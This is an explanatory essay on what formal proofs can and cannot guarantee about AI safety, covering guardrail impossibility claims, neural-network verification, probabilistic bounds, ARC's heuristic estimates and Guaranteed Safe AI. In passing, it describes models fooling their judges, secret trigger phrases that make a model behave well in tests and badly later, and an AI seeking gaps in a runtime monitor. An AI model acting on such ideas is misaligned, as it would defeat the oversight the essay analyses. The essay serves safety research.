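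A newer result seems to count against AI checkers in particular. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) conclude in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The result depends on their definitions. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe. It counts as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

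The proof resembles Turing's. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always finish, and suppose for simplicity that A itself always finishes and isn't random. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text. If A answers "always finishes", G loops forever, and otherwise G finishes at once. A safe system can't answer "always finishes", because that would make the answer false. So G finishes. People who trust A can follow this argument to prove that G finishes. A can never give that answer, so people can solve a problem that A can't, and A is not an AGI.

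Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G for the new system. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the definition of safety to let the system state probabilities that are within 0.25 of the truth. Even then, if the system always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

The theorem is sound, but it has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. A system that answers "don't know" about G hasn't hurt anybody, and one missed puzzle is enough to disqualify it as an AGI. The puzzle is also tailored to the system. Someone could write one about a particular mathematician's verdicts, and she would be stuck in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines in general, and they acknowledge that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast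 number of interesting problems. (Löb's theorem, a related limit on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, mattered more to MIRI, because of its interest in AI that rewrites itself.)

### Finite sets of guardrails

Guardrails are the filters and rules that companies use to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported a proof that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can get past them. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the American standards institute, published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

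*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), an earlier version, gives the details. Vassilev initially assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one that is also forbidden. A checker verifies proofs of statements about these prompts. Vassilev then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

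Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for some large n. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found a prompt x with a proof that the checker verified, and output x. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, and writing n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits. So a program far shorter than n bits would output x, although the checker had verified that no such program exists. The checker therefore can't verify any of these statements once n is large enough, even though many of them are true. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

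Vassilev's argument does not support its conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statements concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know this length to block the prompt. Every x in the argument also comes from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample, since it is finite and nothing gets past it. Such a guardrail is useless, so a correct theorem would have to include a condition about usefulness. Franco and Gershenson prove a theorem of this kind, that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all others through.

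Vassilev's practical advice is sensible anyway. He wants companies to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have. The best reason to do this is the long record of successful attacks on chatbots. A company can also sometimes avoid judging prompts altogether. If the waterworks has a proven limit on the chlorine dose that applies whatever the AI outputs, no prompt can raise that limit.

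### Does every true safety property have a proof?

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues instead that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that actually holds for a system has a formal proof. If he were right, such a property would lack a known proof only because nobody had searched hard enough.

Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorem, guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that fits them (every "model" of the axioms). Suppose the axioms are that a building has at least two floors and that its lift is always at exactly one of them. Every building that fits these axioms always has a floor without the lift, so this can be proved from them. The lift described earlier has exactly four floors, but this can't be proved from the axioms, because a building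 with six floors also fits them. Omohundro's claim extends the theorem from statements true in every structure that fits the axioms to statements true of a particular system, and the theorem doesn't support that step.

We can fix the lift proof by adding an axiom about the number of floors, but for programs that may run forever, adding axioms can't settle every question about safety. Such a program is unsafe if there is a whole number n such that it does harm at step n, so its safety is a question about whole numbers. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a computer, then some truths about whole numbers can't be proved from it. Such axioms also hold in structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A program may be harmless at every ordinary step and yet, in one of these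 structures, do harm at a step with an extra number. The real program is then safe, but its safety doesn't follow from the axioms.

A program could work through every proof from a set of axioms of this kind and open the chlorine valve fully if it ever proves a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever. But a proof from those axioms that the valve stays shut would amount to a proof that they are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Pérez-Acle constructs a similar program for any checker that never certifies an unsafe program. The constructed program opens the safe only if the checker certifies it. Certification would make the program unsafe, so the checker can never certify it, and the program is therefore safe. In his tests with four simple checkers, the program was less than 1,000 characters longer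 than the checker.

People can prove these programs safe by using stronger axioms, for example by assuming that the original ones are consistent. The stronger axioms still leave other safe programs unproved. So any given safe program may have a proof in some reasonable system, but no single system proves them all safe.

Omohundro's argument is stronger when the number of inputs and steps is limited, because a record of every possible run is then a proof, though it may be far too long to write down. His practical advice doesn't need the completeness theorem either. He recommends giving a hard search a time limit and a safe fallback, and not exposing the public to systems whose safety nobody can bound. Melo and colleagues, who start from undecidability, see their work as support for Omohundro and Max Tegmark's plan to build AI from proven components.

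### What remains possible for the waterworks

No checker can reach the right verdict on every control program anyone might write, and no single set of axioms will let the company prove every truth about its software. Neither limit prevents the company from proving that its own controller keeps the chlorine below 4 milligrams per litre in the model, that a risk bound holds, or that a permitted rewrite preserves a goal. If the AI writes new code, the company can require a proof for each piece and reject any piece that lacks one. An outcome proof remains out of reach, but that is because no theorem can establish that the model matches the city. The neural network inside the system performs a fixed number of operations for each answer, so proofs about it are limited by the amount of computation they require, not by undecidability.

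## How much can be proved about a neural network?

The waterworks company can read every number in its neural network, so it has a complete description of what the network computes. But nothing in that description corresponds to a specification. Programmers wrote each function in seL4 to do a particular job, so the verification team could match the code with the specification piece by piece. Nobody writes a neural network's rules; training starts with random values for the network's weights, also called parameters, and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs score well on a set of examples. The trained network may always choose a safe dose of chlorine, but no weight or group of weights is labelled "stay below 4 milligrams per litre".

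The company can still set a limit on the output and ask whether any permitted input breaks it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an answer, but there may be too many cases to check.

### A network with two units

Suppose a very small network compares the readings of two chlorine sensors, x1 and x2, which both lie between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. If the readings are 0.9 and 0.4, then h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0 and y is 0.5. The output is the gap between the two readings, so it can't exceed 1. A verifier has to derive this limit from the formula.

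The method that takes the least computation follows the range of each quantity through the network. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This limit is correct but looser than necessary, because the method allows h1 and h2 to be 1 at the same time, when at least one of them is always 0. These ranges are a sound overapproximation, a model that includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly some it doesn't have. The proof would be finished if a limit of 2 were good enough for the company, but if the company needs a limit of 1, this method can't show whether the network meets it.

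The proof has two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is smaller, then h1 is 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

Larger networks need more splitting. A unit whose input always lies between 2 and 5 needs none, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. A unit whose input could be positive or negative is undecided and has two cases. With k undecided units there can be 2^k combinations of cases, and a verifier may have to rule out every one. For 300 undecided units, that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The number is often far smaller because the units depend on one another. In the small network, for example, the case for h1 determines the case for h2.

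A better approximation can also save work. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels the sensor readings and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The best current verifiers push linear bounds like these through the whole network and split only where the result is too loose.

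### Aircraft advice

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended verification from toy networks to ones that engineers hoped to use. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 or 20 units. The new targets were 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The networks needed less than 3 megabytes of memory and would replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes.

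Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, which no number of simulations can cover. The Reluplex program proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also found that 35 networks could give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the other aircraft was distant and slow, a violation the researchers later judged acceptable. The program ran out of time on some questions.

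One property took 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, to prove for 41 of the networks. That is slow, but far faster than checking 2^300 cases. Katz and colleagues found that after the program had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often all settled. They also showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give fast methods for many other notoriously hard problems, and nobody has found such a method.

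None of these theorems implies that two drones won't collide. They concern the advice, and they contain no model of how the aircraft move.

### The 2026 competition

Verification researchers hold a yearly contest called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 sets in the main track. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, some of which originally took days to check.

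The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, so AI is making both proofs and verifiers easier to write.

The problems vary a good deal:

| Network | Parameters | What a verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is sensible throughout a range of distances, angles and speeds |
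| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a small region around a sentence gets the same label |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A picture keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | The proposed settings exceed physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | A picture keeps its label when selected pixels change slightly |

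The power grid problems are the most similar to the waterworks. The inputs are demands for electricity, the outputs are physical quantities, and engineers already know the limits on voltage and current. A company with a dosing network of this size could reasonably hope for a proof.

A success rate of 94 per cent still makes the field look stronger than it is. Participants vote on which problems count, and the people who propose problems usually choose sizes that verifiers might be able to handle. Those who proposed the vision transformers deliberately gave them few layers. VGG16 is much bigger, but it contributes only 18 problems, and some of those change only a single pixel.

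Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained with up-to-date methods of this kind, that labels 57 per cent of its test pictures correctly. For 35 per cent of the pictures, the verifier could guarantee that the label would stay correct if the picture changed slightly. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of the same pictures correctly, but without the guarantee.

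The verdicts are also weaker than a proof in Lean. A verifier that reports "proved" usually gives no proof that a small independent program could check, so users have to trust the whole verifier. The organisers counted 94 answers from one tool, NeuralSAT, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, though only one from the winner. They hope eventually to require checkable proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds numbers, so a verdict may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

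### How far away are language models?

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K2, an openly published Chinese model, had about a trillion in 2025. Kimi K2 is roughly 7,000 times the size of VGG16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer. Leading companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their current models.

The properties proved in the competition differ from the ones people want proved about advanced AI even more than the networks differ in size. A typical theorem there concerns small changes to one picture, or a network with a handful of numerical inputs. People want to know whether a language model will help someone make a weapon, whatever that person types and however long the conversation lasts.

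*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends verification methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The researchers check whether parts of the model still behave the same way when all these numbers change slightly. These parts include attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. Previous researchers had given two heads the same role, detecting repeated names. Under a tiny change, one head was certain to keep giving the most influence to the same token in all 60 test sentences, while the other was certain to do so in only one. This is an advance for people who study how models work, because looking at the sentences one at a time had not revealed the difference.

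The result is a much smaller step towards safety, because it covers only changes of between 3 and 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. The region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, and replacing even one word takes the input outside it. The results for the whole model also depend on a leftover error, which the researchers estimate by sampling and then multiply by a safety factor of two. They searched 450 cases across two models and found no counterexamples. This is good evidence that the factor is large enough, but it comes from testing, so the result is not quite a proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per example and could certify 41 per cent of the cases, although a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91 per cent might be stable.

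### Certificates with a stated confidence

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of network size by using only the network's outputs. Suppose a network labels camera pictures of the pump room "dry" or "flooded". A program makes 10,000 copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on them and reports the most common label. This majority vote is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

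Suppose an attacker alters the picture slightly. The noisy copies of the altered picture will then look much like the noisy copies of the original, because the noise swamps the alteration. So if nearly all the original copies come out as "dry", most of the altered ones must too, however strange the network is. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019 how large the alteration has to be before the majority can change. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network would label at least a share p of all possible noisy copies "dry", the label is safe up to a distance of

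`R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)`

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.

Nobody can try all possible noisy copies, so the share that the network labels "dry" has to be estimated from a sample. If 9,950 of the 10,000 copies are labelled "dry", we can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true share is at least 0.99. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the safe distance is then 0.58. The attacker could change one pixel by 0.58, or each of 10,000 pixels by 0.0058, and the majority would still be "dry". The theorem about distance is certain, so the remaining doubt, at most one chance in 1,000, is that the sample of copies was misleading.

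The method works on a network of any size, but it takes thousands of runs per picture and certifies only that picture. Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen's smoothed classifier was both correct and certifiably safe up to a distance of 0.5 on 49 per cent of the test pictures. For text, researchers can delete or replace words at random instead of adding noise. The certificate then covers changes to a few words, but not a completely new prompt written by an attacker.

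Sampling can also bound how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard calculation. If 1,000 sampled answers are all harmless, one can be 99 per cent confident that the probability of a harmful answer is below about 0.53 per cent. This bound applies only to that prompt and the randomness setting used. In the paper's example, a model gave no harmful answers at one setting and four at a more random one.

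Their own method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a whole answer. The method searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities, and the true probability of harm can't be lower than this total. It speeds up the search by shifting the numbers computed inside the model in a direction associated with harmful replies. A poor shift only slows the search, because each answer is still counted with its probability under the unmodified model.

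This works on modern language models, but it can only prove a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. Proving an upper bound would require accounting for nearly all the answers the model might give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

### Using the network's own algorithm

Splitting cases and adding noise both treat the weights as meaningless numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs. If they know the algorithm, they may be able to write a much shorter proof.

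Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 tiny transformers, simple relatives of the networks behind chatbots. They trained each to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, so a computer can try them all. This proves a network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the networks, and takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

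The researchers then examined how the networks find the largest number. Each network gives every number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number, so the largest number usually dominates and the network copies it to the output. The order of the list hardly matters. Using some of this knowledge, the researchers needed to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and they extended the result to all other lists with a general argument. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and shows that the accuracy is at least 95.3 per cent on average.

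Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter still, at around 2^21 operations, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70 per cent and some guaranteed almost nothing. The guarantees are weak because the weights contain small irregularities throughout that don't fit the explanation. In practice these mostly cancel, but someone writing a proof can't assume that without showing why, and so has to allow for the worst combination. In a network with many layers, these worst cases compound until the bound is useless.

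Accuracy is also a lenient standard for safety, because an attacker needs only one wrong answer. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 17 million.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proves how a layer of ReLU units carries out its part of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that carry out more general rules for combining two objects, and obtains useful accuracy bounds for most of them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds how much a simplified description of a network's internal values can differ from the actual values. It focuses on one type of layer and does not address how the network handles sequences, which a proof about a chatbot would have to cover.

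So far the method may be more useful for judging explanations than for certifying networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the first use because an accurate and simple explanation yields a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

### Giving up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it drops formal verification's requirement to allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each of size 1. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 10. ARC wants to use 10 unless someone can give a reason to expect the errors to mostly have the same sign. Such an estimate, called a heuristic argument, can be wrong, and a new argument can overturn it.

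The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains what this could achieve. A detector might report a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe would then be 10^−18. Estimating it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, whereas estimating each condition's probability separately would take about three million in total.

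The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the three conditions are independent. If one secret phrase in a prompt triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that behaves well in tests and badly later might have this sort of link. ARC conjectures that such a link can't be a coincidence, so a short explanation of it must exist, and that giving the explanation to an estimator will correct the estimate. Even if the conjecture is true, somebody has to find the explanation, which may be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read. ARC hopes to build it up during training, because the structure could be hard to find in the finished weights.

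The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple layered networks with random weights and estimate their average output over random inputs. Their program calculates the statistics of each layer instead of running inputs through the network. It starts with averages and how pairs of units vary together, then adds finer corrections if there is time. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was greater for rarer events. The researchers also proved that, for sufficiently wide networks of this general kind and a small enough target error, the efficiency gain over sampling is proportional to the width.

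The theorem is about the average error over all random choices of weights. It gives no guarantee for a particular network, and training does not choose weights at random. Earlier work looked at rare outputs more directly. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks to understand why such methods work.

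In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers says they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be a bad sign. *returning to arc*, by the centre's executive director, calls the whole plan "an ambitious bet". That seems fair. The approach is more likely than exact verification to work on large models, but it would produce an estimate rather than a proof, and it has not yet produced one for the safety of a working language model.

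### Nobody can write down "harmful"

Even if a verifier could handle a trillion parameters in an afternoon, someone would still have to specify what it should prove. For the dosing network, the company can write "below 4 milligrams per litre", because the output is a number and chemists know the limit. For a system that writes text or issues commands to other software, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful output. ARC's plan also needs such a definition, in the form of a mathematical function that scores what a model does. The Mike's-Eye View calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and adds that no concise set of mathematical rules has ever captured morality well.

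Researchers rely on substitutes, and the sentence filter in the 2026 competition is one of the more careful ones. Its designers took questions such as requests for medical advice, generated rewordings of each, turned them into lists of 30 numbers and found the smallest box containing all the results. A verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the same label. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the separate language model that turns sentences into numbers.

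Nazeri and colleagues leave the definition of harm to a judge, which can be a list of banned words, another neural network or a human moderator. Their bounds apply to whatever the judge classifies as harmful. If the judge is a neural network, a perfect proof would show only that one network never produces output that another classifies as harmful. ARC points out that a model smarter than its judge could learn to fool it, and training the model to satisfy the judge encourages this.

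Even a perfect judge of the words would miss some harms, because harm often depends on circumstances the words don't describe. Suppose the waterworks system also sends instructions to repair crews. "Open valve 12" is a routine message on most days, but if a crew is working inside the pipe behind the valve, following it could drown them. To tell the two cases apart, a verifier would need to know where the crew is, and the network's weights don't contain that information.

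## Could a proof bound the risk instead of ruling it out?

The waterworks company could avoid verifying a large neural network by not using one to run the pumps. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that developers use networks to discover useful algorithms, then deploy ordinary software that does the same job and comes with a proof. The paper calls this the only path to controllable AGI.

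### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's main building block is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a certain specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding such a proof may take an enormous search, but checking it is easy. One checker they mention, for a system called Metamath, is only 300 lines long. The computer's owner therefore doesn't have to trust the program's author, which may be an AI with bad intentions. In their plan, AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker, and people stay in charge of the specification.

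An attacker could still run an unproved program on a machine that doesn't check for proofs, so the plan also needs "provably compliant hardware", chips that run only programs with a valid proof. Devices that act on the physical world would work the same way. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, the design software would release nothing without a proof that the design was harmless. A DNA synthesiser would also require a proof, as would the drones the terrorists wanted to use to spread the virus. If anyone tampered with the hardware, it would erase its secret keys.

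Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights in small steps, but Tegmark and Omohundro argue that conventional code could do the job just as efficiently once the learning is over. A language model might write this code, or interpretability tools might extract it from a network's weights. Producing the code is the most doubtful part of the plan. Gross and colleagues needed a good deal of work to explain even networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and the shortest proofs gave weak guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI able to turn everything it knows into code may already have to be an AGI, which would make the method too late.

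Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only path relies on Omohundro's claim that every true safety property has a proof. This claim holds for a machine with finitely many states. If a property of such a machine has no proof, the property is false, and a powerful hostile AI may find a way to violate it. They accept that a machine can be safe even though nobody has found the proof. They still insist on explicit proofs because a clever adversary can manufacture evidence but can't prove a falsehood.

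That is a good reason to prefer a proof to a test report when both are available. But an attacker who can't fake the theorem can still undermine the proof's assumptions by attacking the sensor or the specification. The plan also depends on nearly every maker of powerful chips taking part.

Tegmark and Omohundro set their readers several research problems, including proving that bad outcomes have probabilities below a specified limit. A year later, both helped write the paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, which gives such limits a much larger role.

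### A gate between the AI and the world

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself: a world model, a specification, and a verifier that tries to prove that each action the AI proposes meets the specification in the model. For the waterworks, it could work like this:

1. A neural network proposes a schedule of pumping, dosing and valve openings for the next hour.
2. The verifier takes the schedule together with the world model, which includes the pipes, the current water levels and the positions of the repair crews.
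3. It tries to prove that the chlorine stays below 4 milligrams per litre and that no water enters a pipe where a crew is working.
4. If it succeeds, the schedule goes to the pumps. Otherwise the network has to propose another one, or a simpler controller takes over.

The proof is about the schedule, so nobody has to understand the network, as with the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed. The network may have a trillion parameters, and its goal may even be to flood the city. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore leave open how developers build the AI and don't require it to be interpretable. This is a big advantage over methods that verify networks directly, which work only on small ones.

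The advantage shrinks when the AI's output is a system that acts. If the network proposes a second network to control the pumps for the next month, the verifier has to prove something about that second network, and the number of cases may again become very large. The company can avoid this by checking one short schedule at a time, but then the verifier has to be fast enough to keep up.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a few of the levels.

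| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: a complete description of everything people might want |
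| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5 for world models uses no model at all, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 10 for verifiers also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. They say level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people only need to understand the few hundred lines of the checker.

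A designer can mix levels within a system, for example by modeling a sensor very rigorously and the users more roughly. But a high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would produce perfect proofs about a simulator that nobody understands. The most disputed question about the approach is whether anyone can build good enough models and specifications for open-ended systems.

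### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The verifier's result can take three forms. Suppose the waterworks has ten pumps, and in the model each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. Each pump either works or fails, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

A verifier that checks all 1,024 combinations, and finds that the chlorine stays below the limit in every one, has produced a yes-or-no proof.

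If each check is slow, the verifier can start with the most likely combinations. The 56 combinations in which at most two pumps fail have a total probability of 0.999886. If the chlorine stays below the limit in all 56, the verifier has proved that the probability of a violation is at most 0.000114, or about 1 in 8,800, without checking the other 968. This risk bound gets tighter as the verifier checks more combinations.

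The weakest form is an estimate that would become exact with unlimited computation. A program could simulate random days and count the violations. If the chlorine exceeds the limit whenever three or more pumps fail, 1,000 simulated days will most likely contain no violation, and the program will estimate the risk as zero. Simulating more days will bring the estimate closer to the truth. With simple random sampling, statisticians can calculate how large the error is likely to be, but for more complicated methods, such as sampling guided by a neural network, there may be no useful formula for the error. Dalrymple and colleagues still count some of these estimates as quantitative guarantees. That is a loose use of the word "guaranteed", because such an estimate may be badly wrong when the company has to decide.

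Listing combinations works for ten pumps but not for a system that can evolve in infinitely many ways. For such systems, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, relies on certificates, mathematical objects that may be hard to find but are easy to check. One kind is the supermartingale, a score whose average never increases.

Suppose a disturbance has pushed the chlorine one notch above normal, and six notches above normal is dangerous. In the model, the controller brings the level down a notch each minute with a probability of 10/11, but with a probability of 1/11 the level goes up a notch instead. Give a level that is k notches above normal the score

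`s = 10^(k − 6)`

The dangerous level then has a score of 1, and the starting level has a score of 1/100,000. One notch up multiplies the score by ten and one notch down divides it by ten, so the average score a minute later is

`(1/11) × 10s + (10/11) × s/10 = s`

The average therefore stays at 1/100,000 for as long as the disturbance lasts. Scores are never negative, and the score at the dangerous level is 1. If the chance of reaching that level before the chlorine returns to normal were greater than 1 in 100,000, the average would be greater too. So the chance is at most 1 in 100,000, however long the disturbance lasts.

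Anyone can check this with a few lines of arithmetic. Finding a suitable score is the hard part, and for a realistic system researchers may train a neural network to represent one. An error in that network can't produce a false guarantee, because a separate program checks that the score has the required properties. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a project on such certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

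### Small risks add up

Suppose a proof shows that in each step the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever happened in earlier steps. The probability of getting through one step is then at least 0.9999, and the probability of getting through n steps is at least 0.9999ⁿ. For 1,000 steps:

`1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095`

The probability of at least one failure is at most about 9.5 per cent. Adding up the bounds for each step gives 10 per cent, which is slightly looser but holds even if each step's bound is only an average over everything that might have happened before.

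If each step is an hour, 1,000 steps take about six weeks. After a year, the bound rises to 58 per cent. The city was willing to accept one dangerous incident in 10,000 years, so the company would need an hourly bound of about 1 in 88 million.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula to the chance that the world model is wrong. Suppose the verifier has proved that no failure is possible in the model, but at each step there is a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that the real waterworks departs from the model. After 1,000 steps, the verifier can again guarantee only that the probability of failure is at most 9.5 per cent. To lower this figure, someone would have to improve the model or notice when it goes wrong, because a better proof wouldn't change it.

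Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI's plans only for a limited time. Verifying one hour ahead involves far fewer possible futures than verifying a year ahead, and each check can start from fresh measurements instead of predictions. Risk still accumulates, however. If the company verifies every hour separately, and each proof allows a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total allowed risk after 1,000 hours is still 9.5 per cent. Shorter periods help because the company can prove a smaller risk for each hour and can stop before the next one.

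Shutting down an AI controller can be dangerous. A city still needs water, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should switch off the controller of a moving car. They therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring things to a safe state. The backup takes over when the verifier can't prove the next plan safe, or when a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming measurements with the world model, finds a mismatch.

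The backup can perform worse than the AI, but it needs stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. At the waterworks, it might add a fixed, modest dose of chlorine and run the pumps on a standard schedule. That would waste electricity, but the proof would be much simpler and could omit some assumptions, such as that the flow sensors are accurate.

The specification also has to ensure that the backup can still keep the water safe. A schedule might keep the chlorine at every tap below the limit for one hour while filling a reservoir with water that will push the taps over the limit in the next. By the time the verifier rejects the next schedule, no controller can prevent this. So each hourly proof has to show both that the hour is safe and that the backup could safely take over at the end of it.

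A good monitor and backup can greatly reduce the risk. If the monitor catches 99 out of 100 departures from the model in time, and the backup handles all of those safely, the risk per step falls from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million. Over 1,000 steps, it falls from 9.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the company needs evidence for the 99-in-100 figure, and past faults may be a poor guide if an attacker, or the AI itself, is looking for departures the monitor misses.

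### ARIA's gatekeeper

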